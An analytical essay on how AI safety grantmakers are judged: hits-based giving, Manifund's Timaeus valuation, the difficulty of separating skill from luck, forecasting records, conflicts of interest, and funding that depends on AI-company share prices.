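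Even if one accepts the method behind it, the figure of $7.6 million depends on Resolution receiving the full grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that only $108 million is guaranteed, and that the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. If only the guaranteed sum is counted, the stake grows 36 times, to about $5.2 million, which only just matches the programme's budget.

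Early investors in a startup also own a smaller share of it after each new round. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, an early stake would have shrunk to 51% of its original share (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The $7.6 million would fall to $3.9 million, or to about $2.6 million counting only the guaranteed money. However, 20% is a cautious guess at Timaeus's part in the merger. Of the seven founders that Resolution lists, four came from Timaeus and three from the UK AI Security Institute. If Timaeus received half the credit, Manifund's method would give a return of 133 times.

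A more basic problem is that Manifund's calculation counts a grant, which is a cost, as a return. A startup's share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and they can eventually compare the price with real profits. Resolution's $160 million shows that one funder thinks highly of its plans. If the research fails, the world will have spent $160 million for little benefit, but the calculation will still show a 53-fold return.

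Later grants to a project are not independent evidence that the first one was wise. Manifund (2025) wrote that public comments from two of its regrantors had probably helped Timaeus raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Attracting money to a good project is a benefit, but the same process could make a weak project look like a hit.

Manifund's own earlier review was more modest. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025) thought that Timaeus would probably have found other funding, and credited the regrantors with helping it start several months sooner. Richardson also judged the grant by its original purpose and concluded that developmental interpretability had proved worth pursuing, partly because the team had published many papers on it. Richardson described these opinions as low-confidence, and an expert in the field would be a better judge, but Richardson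 at least considered what the research achieved.

### Choosing the best cases

In 2026, Manifund used the Timaeus grant and several other successes to raise money. It argued that because giving is hits-based, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of ...".

This can be true if the successes are large enough, as with the early USAID grants. But the economists who studied those grants had estimates of benefits such as cleaner water and fewer road deaths, while most of Manifund's evidence is that its recipients later grew, raised money or produced tools that other researchers use.

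Any programme that makes enough grants will have some recipients that later attract a large funder by chance. If each of 50 projects independently has a 5% chance of doing so for reasons unrelated to the value of its work, there is a 92% chance that at least one will, and the programme can then present it as a hit. Other funders also select their best cases. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former manager, picks out grants that looked "great" in hindsight, including those to Robert Miles and MATS. Such lists are useful for finding projects to study, but they are weak evidence about a fund as a whole.

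A review of a grant is more informative when the applicant specified beforehand what the money would buy. For a smaller Manifund grant, the researcher Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research, and promised a polished report for policymakers if he got the higher amount. He eventually raised more than $17,000, but the report was never made. The survey came out and drew about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition. Richardson still approved of the grant, while Neel Nanda, one of the regrantors who had funded it, was less sure. Readers can weigh that disagreement for themselves by comparing the results with what Leech had promised.

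### Paying for results

Some funders would rather reward success than predict it. They can offer a retroactive prize, which pays for a project after it has worked. Most people can't wait years to be paid, so investors can cover the costs through an impact certificate, in return for a share of any later prize.

*The Survival and Flourishing Fund*, an archive page that quotes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example involving an animal-rights law. Two investors hold the certificates. After the law passes, a charity decides it would have paid $75,000 to get such a law and buys the certificates for that amount. Each investor receives $37,500, a 50% profit, so each must have put in $25,000. If the law had failed, they would have lost their money. In theory, investors have a reason to look for good projects, and the charity doesn't have to guess which ones will work.

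Manifund began partly as an attempt to make this happen. It built a trial market with Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and runs the ACX Grants programme. The trial covered small forecasting projects because Alexander felt able to act as the prize funder for those. In another market described on Astral Codex Ten, investors could try to sell their certificates to any of five funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund. *What happened to impact markets*, Manifund's 2026 account, concludes that small trials did not work out because few people have the judgment of a good early investor and the arrangements were too complicated for the sums involved. Its author offered a session on the subject at a conference that year, but nobody signed up.

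The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) still uses a version of the idea in its speculation grants. Each grantmaker's budget grows or shrinks depending on how highly the projects they chose are later valued in the S-process. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* reports that about 40 people had a combined $20 million to grant by early 2025, up from $4 million at the start.

The settlement rewards speculators for predicting what the recommenders will like. In 2024 a lab at the Australian National University received a speculation grant of $480,000, but the recommenders valued it at $32,000. The difference made up more than half of the $850,000 by which speculation grants exceeded the final recommendations that year. The speculator may have made a mistake or may have seen something the recommenders missed, and the settlement doesn't show which.

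Retroactive rewards can also encourage dangerous projects. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 50% chance of doing $2 million of harm. On average, it does $500,000 of net harm. But its certificates sell for $1 million if it succeeds and are worthless if it fails. An investor who bought all of them for $300,000 would make an average profit of $200,000, despite the expected harm.

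Prize funders could prevent this by refusing to pay more than a project's expected value at the outset, counting the harm it might have done. The certificates in this example would then be worthless even after a success, and no sensible investor would buy them. However, the funders would have to judge how risky the project had looked beforehand, which is the kind of judgment that retroactive funding was supposed to make unnecessary. They could do this fairly only if someone had recorded the risks at the time.

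### What to write down at the start

Funders often describe their expectations too vaguely for anyone to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander announced $50,000 for software to detect fabricated data and said he didn't always expect such projects "to go anywhere". His remark is more candid than most grant announcements, but it could mean a 5% or a 50% chance of success.

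The table shows what the regrantors could have recorded for Timaeus in August 2023. The odds are invented.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether developmental interpretability is worth pursuing |
| A result that someone can check | 50% chance that outside researchers reproduce a main finding by the end of 2025 |
| What would count as a hit | 5% chance that a leading AI company uses the method in safety tests by 2028 |
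| What would happen without the grant | 70% chance that another funder pays within six months |
| Possible harm | 3% chance that companies mainly use the findings to build more powerful models |
| Reason for doubt | The theory may not apply to the largest models |
| Review | An outside expert checks the results in early 2026 and again in 2028 |

From this record, a reviewer would know that the regrantors had expected to save a few months rather than rescue the project, and that Resolution's $160 million was not the intended result. For hits-based giving, the forecast of a hit matters most, because a funder that predicts only modest, likely results can be very accurate without ever finding out whether its long shots succeed.

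One such record is little evidence of a grantmaker's skill, so the funder would need to keep records for every grant and for a sample of rejected applications. It should also decide in advance which grants it will review. If it can't review them all, it should review all the largest ones and choose the rest at random, so that staff can't pick only the successes. A short final report from every recipient would have filled most of the gaps in Sempere's table.

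Some reviews can stay private. Sempere kept most individual verdicts private because a mistaken one could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. A funder could publish its forecasts and results as totals, without names, and let an outside reviewer check them against the full records.

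## Can good judgment be told from luck?

Even a funder that carefully reviews every grant may not learn whether its grantmakers have good judgment, because hits are rare. Suppose funder A's grants hit 10% of the time and funder B's 5%. If all hits are equally valuable, A does twice as much good per dollar. But after 20 grants each:

- A has no hits 12% of the time
- B has two or more hits 26% of the time
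- B has more hits than A 17% of the time, and the same number 21% of the time

An observer who chose the funder with more hits would therefore pick the worse one, or find the two tied on hits, in almost four cases out of ten.

By the usual statistical standard, a comparison should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and only a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. Those two requirements correspond to 0.842 and 1.96 standard errors. The average of the two hit rates is 7.5%, so the number of grants each funder needs is:

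n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.95)]² ÷ (0.1 − 0.05)² ≈ 435

A wider gap would show up sooner. If A's rate were 20%, about 76 grants each would be enough.

A funder that makes 40 grants a year would need 11 years to make 435. If each grant takes five years to show results, the funder would have all the results after 16 years, when many of the original grantmakers will have left. The calculation also assumes that grants succeed or fail independently. Grants that all depend on one view of how AI will develop provide less information than the same number of independent grants.

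The problem is much worse when some hits are worth far more than others. Suppose one hit in 20 is worth 100 ordinary ones. These giant hits would supply 84% of the value. A would find one in every 200 grants and B one in every 400, and telling these rates apart would take about 9,400 grants from each.

### Persistence in venture capital

Investors have the same problem and have studied it with far better data. A private equity firm, whether it specialises in venture capital or in buying established companies, raises a new fund every few years. If skill matters, firms that did well with one fund should do well with the next.

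*Private Equity Performance* (Kaplan and Schoar, 2005) found that performance persisted from one of a firm's funds to the next in a sample of 746 funds. When a firm's previous fund had done 10 percentage points better relative to the stock market, its next fund did about 5 points better on average, and about 7 points better in venture capital. Researchers have found hardly any such persistence among mutual funds.

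Some of the persistence comes from shared market conditions rather than skill, because a firm's consecutive funds overlap in time and benefit from the same booms. Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, attributed 44% of the correlation between the returns of a firm's funds to this overlap. They still found large, lasting differences between firms. The top quarter of private equity firms had expected returns 7 to 8 percentage points a year above the bottom quarter.

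Skill can matter a great deal in venture investing and still be hard to identify from a firm's results. If a firm's first five funds put it in the top quarter, there is only a 37% chance that its expected future returns belong there too, compared with 25% for a firm chosen at random. An investor would need to see 25 or more funds from a firm to be reasonably sure, and about 95% of venture firms have managed five or fewer.

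Delayed results make it even harder to tell good judgment from luck. Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, found that when a venture firm's previous fund finished in the top quarter, its next fund did so 45% of the time. But investors have to decide whether to back the next fund before the previous one has finished. When the previous fund was in the top quarter at that point, the next fund finished there only 33.5% of the time. An AI safety funder deciding whether to renew a grantmaker's budget after two or three years is in a similar position, with much less informative interim figures.

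### Success that breeds success

Persistence may not come from skill at all. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) studied individual investments (46,013 of them, according to IESE Insight) and measured success by how many companies went public. Each extra success among a venture firm's first ten investments predicted a success rate 1.6 percentage points higher on its later investments, which succeeded about 20% of the time on average.

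About half of this advantage disappeared when the economists compared investments in the same year, state, industry and stage. To separate luck from skill in the rest, they predicted each firm's early success from how well other firms had done in the same markets. Early success that came only from being in the right market predicted later success just as strongly. The successful firms were also no better than others at choosing new markets.

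Early success changed which deals the firms could get. They joined larger groups of investors and put money into later-stage companies, whose prospects are easier to judge. The economists concluded that founders and other investors probably mistook early luck for ability and offered these firms better opportunities. The advantage took a decade or more to fade.

A funder with one famous success could attract better applicants in the same way. A donor gains less from this than an investor does, because those applicants could often have raised the money elsewhere.

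Being in the right market also makes Open Philanthropy's record in AI safety harder to interpret, because many of its early grantees grew along with the whole field. Choosing the field may have been its most valuable decision, but nobody can calculate a success rate from one decision.

*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) reports the most sceptical result. It compares the portfolios of 8,249 investors with 1,000 random versions of each, replacing every company with one drawn at random from the same year, industry and region. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to do extremely well, but they were slightly less likely to consist entirely of companies that failed to raise more money.

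This does not prove that venture investors lack skill. The random draws came from companies that other venture investors had already chosen, so the comparison could not detect any skill the whole industry shares. The researchers also measured success by how much a company raised in its next round, which has the same weakness as Manifund's valuation of Timaeus. But donors can usefully apply the same method, comparing the best performer with the best result that chance alone would produce in a group of that size.

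Suppose 20 regrantors each make 20 grants, and each grant has a 5% chance of being a hit. The average regrantor gets one hit, but there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 20 gets three or more. A donor who gave that regrantor a larger budget would be rewarding luck.

### Forecasts as an earlier test

Forecasts about a grant's progress provide more evidence, and sooner. Open Philanthropy made its first numerical predictions in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. A typical prediction was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. Each grant write-up contained three to eight forecasts, so 20 grants could produce 60 to 160 results to check.

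Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed the 2,850 predictions staff had made by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were due and staff had marked 743 as true or false. The predictions were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance, for example, happened roughly 60% of the time. The clearest exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight of these. Events given a 6% chance on average happened 12% of the time, which also suggests some overconfidence.

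A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If half of all predicted events happen, for example, someone who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell events apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

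Open Philanthropy's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.217, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Untrained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored about 0.21, though on different questions. Open Philanthropy's staff were weak at separating likely events from unlikely ones, scoring 0.037 out of a possible 0.25 on a measure where higher is better. One explanation is that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

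The true accuracy may be lower, because grantmakers usually scored their own predictions and could give themselves the benefit of the doubt. They had also left 487 overdue predictions unscored, often waiting until the grant came up for renewal. Long-term forecasts were no less accurate than short-term ones, but staff may have attempted long-term forecasts only on easier questions.

These results are modest evidence that the staff understood their grantees, but they aren't evidence that the staff could find hits, because most of Prieto's examples concern milestones such as hiring or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant.

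There is little newer evidence. Coefficient Giving still uses forecasts internally but does not seem to have published accuracy figures since 2022. In February 2026 it announced that it was winding down its separate fund for forecasting projects. GiveWell reviewed its own forecasts in 2024 and found that its staff and grantees were often too optimistic about how quickly work would be finished. It planned to repeat the analysis every year.

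### The dispute over AI timelines

A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive matters far more than one of whether a grantee will hire on schedule, because it can affect a funder's whole strategy. But such forecasts are hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found that many were too vague to judge.

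In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that Open Philanthropy had been badly wrong about AI and that its mistaken views had controlled its funding. He pointed to two reports by its researchers. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, and when someone could afford it. Her median date was 2050. Joe Carlsmith later put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5%.

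Yudkowsky thought Carlsmith had reached a low figure by multiplying the probabilities of many separate steps. Six steps that each seem 60% likely have less than a 5% chance of all happening if they are independent, but that chance is much higher if each step makes the next more likely.

Yudkowsky said that Open Philanthropy's staff had told him these reports represented the views that would decide MIRI's chances of funding. He co-founded MIRI and so was not neutral, but he asked for evidence against his account, in the form of examples of people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, and who had real power over grants before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He did not count cases where Open Philanthropy had only allowed dissenters to speak.

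A former researcher at the Berkeley centre agreed that in 2020 the organisation's overall view was roughly a 30-year median timeline for AI and a 10% chance of ruin. The researcher doubted that this had much effect on technical grants, because people usually plan for the scenarios in which their work can help most, and in those scenarios AI arrives soon and is dangerous. Another commenter said that Open Philanthropy had aimed most of its AI safety money at such scenarios.

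The fullest reply came from the person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036 and 50% by 2060. By the time of the dispute he thought it would more likely than not arrive by about 2031, and he accepted that his earlier forecasts might count as bad ones.

But he denied that bad forecasts must lead to bad decisions. A trader can decide well whether to buy a stock without working out the odds of every future price. He had regularly asked what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. A 10% chance by 2036 was enough to justify urgent work. He also thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have been worse, because many of them wanted less policy work and treated spending as a goal in itself.

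Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He compared giving the 10% figure to an expensively dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink within a week. In his view, a funder with such beliefs attracts researchers who tell it what it wants to hear. He noted that Open Philanthropy had run a contest for criticism of its worldview and given all the prize money to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk.

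One commenter replied with a different case. In 2022 a group of elite forecasters predicted that the most expensive AI training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, although Cotra had already forecast runs costing $1 billion by 2025. If the forecasters had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they would have predicted much faster progress.

Another commenter applied the same test to Yudkowsky. He had bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and the commenter inferred from this and a later remark that his median was between 2028 and 2030. If AI able to replace humanity arrives after about 2037, Cotra's date will have been closer. Yudkowsky replied that he had mainly told Cotra that nobody knew, and that her estimate was too late.

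Yudkowsky was largely right about what Open Philanthropy believed, and rapid progress since 2020 has made a median of 2050 look much too late. His claim about funding is weaker, because Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI, $7.7 million, in the same year as Cotra's report. Its 2016 case for working on AI also depended on the chance that the technology would arrive within 20 years.

Timelines could still have affected how fast it spent. Spreading a fixed sum evenly over ten years instead of thirty triples annual spending. Karnofsky's reply gives a reason not to rush but does not show that the pace was right. To settle that, someone would have to identify good projects that went unfunded because staff thought there was plenty of time.

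### What a donor can learn from 20 grants

A donor who has to choose a grantmaker now cannot wait for 435 grants, and does not need that much proof. Suppose the donor thinks a grantmaker is equally likely to be as good as funder A or only as good as funder B. Three hits in 20 grants are about 3.2 times as likely from A as from B:

(0.10 ÷ 0.05)³ × (0.90 ÷ 0.95)¹⁷ ≈ 3.2

That raises the chance that the grantmaker is as good as A from 50% to 76%. No hits would lower it to 25%. Either result could reasonably lead a donor to move some money, provided the donor did not choose this grantmaker because of the hits.

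A short record can also disprove an extravagant claim. If 30% of a funder's grants were hits, the chance of finding none in 20 would be less than one in 1,000. But refusing to fund anyone without a record can be a mistake. Harris and colleagues found that among venture funds raised after 2000, the first funds in a series did at least as well on average as funds whose predecessors had looked best when investors had to decide.

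In AI safety, even 435 grants would leave the main question open, because donors can count only proxies for a hit, such as an organisation that grew or a company that adopted a safety test. A long record could show that a grantmaker is honest about the odds and good at finding people who deliver what they promise. Donors would still have to judge for themselves whether those people were working on the right problem.

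## Do personal and financial ties distort the choice of grants?

When grantmakers can't tell from results who has good judgment, they rely heavily on people they know and trust. In a young field, those people are often friends, housemates or former colleagues of the applicants. Many institutions would tell a grantmaker with such a tie to stay out of the decision. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that a hits-based funder should not make this a general rule.

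He used himself as an example. Through his interest in effective altruism, he had made friends and shared a house with people who thought much as he did, and he valued their opinions more than almost anyone's. If they could neither advise him nor apply for grants, his organisation would lose some of its best ideas. A lost idea is harder to replace for a hits-based funder than for one whose grants all do about the same amount of good, because it might have been the funder's next hit.

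Karnofsky accepted that such ties made it much harder to be objective. Staff would therefore tell decision-makers about relevant relationships, look for the best arguments against a grant, and consult colleagues who had no ties to the applicant. They would also try to understand the main issues themselves and ask how a friendship might be affecting their view. These steps happen inside the funder, so outsiders cannot tell how well they worked for a particular grant.

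### Better informed and more biased

A simple model shows how much bias a friend's knowledge can make up for. Suppose projects' true values, after subtracting their costs, follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A grantmaker funds every project that seems to be worth more than 0. A stranger's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. A friend's errors have a standard deviation of only 0.5, but the friend also overrates every project by 0.5. The average gain per application is:

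- if the stranger decides: 0.18
- if the friend decides: 0.32
- if someone else corrects the friend's estimate for the bias: 0.36

In the model, a funder who is the applicant's friend makes better decisions than a stranger would, unless the friend's bias is more than about 1.3. But the model assumes that the funder can afford every project that looks worthwhile. With a fixed budget, a grant to an overrated friend can use up money that would have gone to a stranger with a better project. A funder may also know a lot about a friend's character but very little about whether their research will work.

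In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li found that NIH reviewers were better informed about proposals close to their own research, but also more biased in favour of them. On balance, their knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Li measured closeness by whether a reviewer had cited the applicant's work, so the result may not apply to personal ties such as sharing a house.

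*Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) suggests that recusal, in which a reviewer with a tie takes no part in the decision, doesn't always remove favouritism. The study covered 114 fellowship applications to Sweden's Medical Research Council. Applicants with a link to a committee member got higher scores than equally productive applicants without one, even though that member had not scored them. The other reviewers seem to have scored their colleague's associates generously.

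### Insiders and outsiders

Shared beliefs can be harder to correct than favouritism because they can distort choices even when everyone acts fairly. If three advisers formed their views in the same conversations, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three people who reached the same conclusion separately. A funder who asks all three advisers may feel well informed and still miss an objection that an outsider would raise immediately.

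Networks also make it easier to fund insiders. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a manager explained a $30,000 grant to a researcher who was between jobs. The manager thought it was easier to help someone the community already trusted than to find an equally skilled outsider, who would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust. This is a sensible reason for one grant, but if every funder reasons this way, newcomers will always look harder to fund.

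A shortage of grantmakers has a similar effect. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. FAR.AI, which ran a grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, says on its *Grantmaking* page that it could consider only researchers nominated by established experts because it lacked the capacity to evaluate others. Hazell adds that grantmakers also recruit founders for new projects. A grantmaker may later have to decide whether to renew support for an organisation they helped to create. They will know it well, but may be reluctant to conclude that it has failed.

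### The OpenAI disclosure

Open Philanthropy disclosed close ties to OpenAI on the page for its 2017 grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

A year earlier, every grant had needed approval from Karnofsky and Tuna. If that was still the rule, disclosing the ties to the decision-makers would have informed only Tuna, because Karnofsky already knew about them. The page does not record whether he stepped back from the decision, or whether anyone without ties to OpenAI reviewed the case independently. It presented the existing relationships partly as an advantage, since they would help the two organisations communicate. It also described OpenAI's leaders as sharing Open Philanthropy's values. Friends are well placed to judge whether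 they share values, but they are also likely to be too generous.

A funder with no friends at OpenAI might also have chosen it, since DeepMind, the other main candidate, belonged to Google and hardly needed a grant. The ties therefore do not prove that the choice was wrong, but the choice would have been easier to trust if someone without such ties had examined it first.

Readers know about these ties because Open Philanthropy published them. But in August 2017, five months after publishing the page, it stopped disclosing relationships publicly by default and removed most of its earlier disclosures. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some of those disclosures had needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. That concern is reasonable, especially for romantic relationships, but a funder could protect privacy and still publish how many of its grants involved a close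 tie and how often it used an independent reviewer.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grantmakers to list their relevant relationships and financial interests and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends what to do, such as telling the people who approve the grant about the conflict, appointing an independent reviewer, or removing the grantmaker from the investigation. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, as Karnofsky did at OpenAI.

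### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund relied more on public disclosure. Its managers were part-time and often knew the individuals who applied. In February 2020 the fund asked for comments on a draft called *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, which set out these rules:

| Manager's tie to the applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Current partner, partner within the past year, or close family | Recusal |
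| Housemate | Public disclosure if the manager takes part and the fund makes the grant |
| Close friend, seen for about four hours a month | Disclosure |
| Joint project involving at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours' work | Disclosure |
| Ordinary friend | Nothing |

Several commenters thought the draft was too lax. One wanted recusal for close friends and active collaborators. Another suggested that a recused manager could still give information about an applicant but leave the other managers to investigate and vote. A third warned that if managers with a conflict still made the decision in practice, the policy would achieve nothing and the fund would favour people already in the community.

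Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, replied that usually only one or two of them understood a project well enough to judge it, and those managers often had ties to the applicant. The whole team could spend at most about an hour together on each grant. In Habryka's experience, people who recused themselves stopped arguing for the grant, so it usually failed. If the others took the recused manager's word, the recusal would only hide who had decided. Habryka preferred to seek more outside references when a manager had a tie.

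One of the 2019 grants shows how little protection outside assessment can give. A manager recommended $30,000 for someone who had been chief technology officer of a company the two had founded together. The manager disclosed this, called the research promising, and said that researchers at MIRI would assess its quality. But the Long-Term Future Fund also gave MIRI $50,000 in that round, so the assessors worked for another grantee. They may have been excellent judges of the research, but they were poorly placed to notice a mistake that the whole network shared.

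EA Funds, which ran the fund, later drafted an internal policy that made recusal the default and public disclosure optional. The other managers could still ask the recused person for information. If nobody else could judge the application, EA Funds would try to send it to another grantmaker, and would let someone with a conflict of interest decide only as a last resort. The policy meets much of Habryka's objection, but donors learn less about the ties behind each grant.

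### Money from AI companies

The source of a funder's wealth could affect everything it funds in AI, whereas a friendship affects only grants to that friend. Moskovitz and Tallinn, for example, both invested in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. They did not name the nonprofit, which will still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise. Coefficient Giving's published policy restricts its staff's investments but does not mention its donors' investments.

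People have moved between funders and companies too. In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, where his wife is president and her brother is chief executive. He went to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Berger had been running Open Philanthropy since 2023.

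Karnofsky led the development of a new version of the policy, which came out in February 2026. It recommended that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and required that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky himself pointed out that many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the organisations best able to do the reviews. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who own them.

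Organisations differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The publication Transformer found no published rules on donations from these companies' employees at MIRI, FAR.AI or the Center for AI Safety. Transformer itself depends partly on money from Coefficient Giving, its main funder, which also funds AI safety work.

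Donors could distort the field without asking for favours if they sincerely prefer safety work that companies find easy to accept, such as testing models, to campaigns for a halt to AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The refusal is weak evidence for this, because a funder with no stake in Anthropic might also think a pause campaign was a bad idea. Open Philanthropy's large grants to MIRI don't settle the question either, since it made them before Anthropic existed and before MIRI campaigned for a halt.

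### When share prices fall

Even donors who never interfere can leave their grantees dependent on AI companies' success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". For example, an evaluator that gets 60% of its income from donated Anthropic shares would lose 30% of its income if the share price halved and donors gave the same number of shares.

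How much this matters depends on why the price falls. If AI turns out to be less powerful than investors hoped, there may be less need for scrutiny. If the price falls after a serious accident, evaluators will lose money just as their work becomes more urgent. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report could also reduce its own funding.

Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and did not have the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that philanthropy has to pay for independent expertise because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. This is a good argument for funding evaluators, but their budgets still depend on share prices. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged a related problem, its large share of AI safety funding, and has asked other donors to correct its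 blind spots.

Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, told Transformer that nobody would demand the return of money Anthropic's employees had earned legitimately, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Unlike FTX's collapse, a fall in share prices would therefore threaten only future grants, not money that recipients already had.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost to a hits-based funder | What it can miss |
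|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to colleagues | Very little | Colleagues may have the same friends and beliefs |
| Public disclosure | Less privacy, and some reluctance to make grants that look bad | Readers learn about the tie but not its effect |
| Full recusal | May lose the only person who understands the project | Colleagues may still favour the applicant |
| Outside reviewer | Time, and the rejection of some good but unusual ideas | A reviewer from the same network may make the same mistake |
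| Several independent funders | A greater chance that someone funds a harmful project | All may depend on the same companies' shares |

It is often a good compromise to let the person with the tie argue for the grant while someone else decides. This keeps most of the knowledge that full recusal would lose. In the earlier example, correcting a friend's biased estimate gave the best result. But the person deciding has to know enough to disagree, and few people do. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said that trouble hiring technical grantmakers had held back the organization's work on AI safety.

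The right amount of checking therefore depends on the size of the grant and the harm it could do. For a low-risk $30,000 grant, disclosure and a quick second opinion may be enough. For a $30 million grant, a funder could spend $100,000, about 0.3% of the total, on reviewers from outside its network. The reviewers would not need a veto, and the funder can still go ahead if the specialist can answer their objections.

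None of this helps with dependence on share prices, because there is no single person to recuse. Donors can reduce that dependence by selling shares soon after they are allowed to and paying for several years of work in advance. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard, so organisations that expect this money should not spend it yet. But paying in advance makes it harder for a hits-based funder to stop funding a project that is clearly failing.

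## Does the strategy still fit a well-funded field?

When Open Philanthropy made its first bets on AI safety, the whole field had a few million dollars a year. By 2025 Coefficient Giving alone was giving it about $400 million.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
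| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $30 million | about $50 million |
| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

The 2026 figures are rough. Longview's figure is twice what it moved in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess at AI safety's share of a larger budget. The totals also count some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own small grants.

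Funding has clearly grown. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Public money is still small by comparison. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has £27 million from governments, charities and companies.

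### What AI fortunes could add

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard reports that its seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is worth $112 billion at that price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth another $75 billion, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

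Very little of this money has reached anyone yet. The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, though it has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the foundation's tax filing. Anthropic's fund will be a company rather than a foundation, so the law will not require it to pay out at least 5% of its assets each year (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, 2026).

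Most of the money may also go to other causes. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor) lists four programmes. Only one, "AI resilience", covers the safety of AI models, and it also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on children. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) reports that the foundation has put more than $125 million into health and biology datasets alone. The only example Anthropic gives of what its fund might address is AI's effect on jobs. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic will keep its own safety research inside the company.

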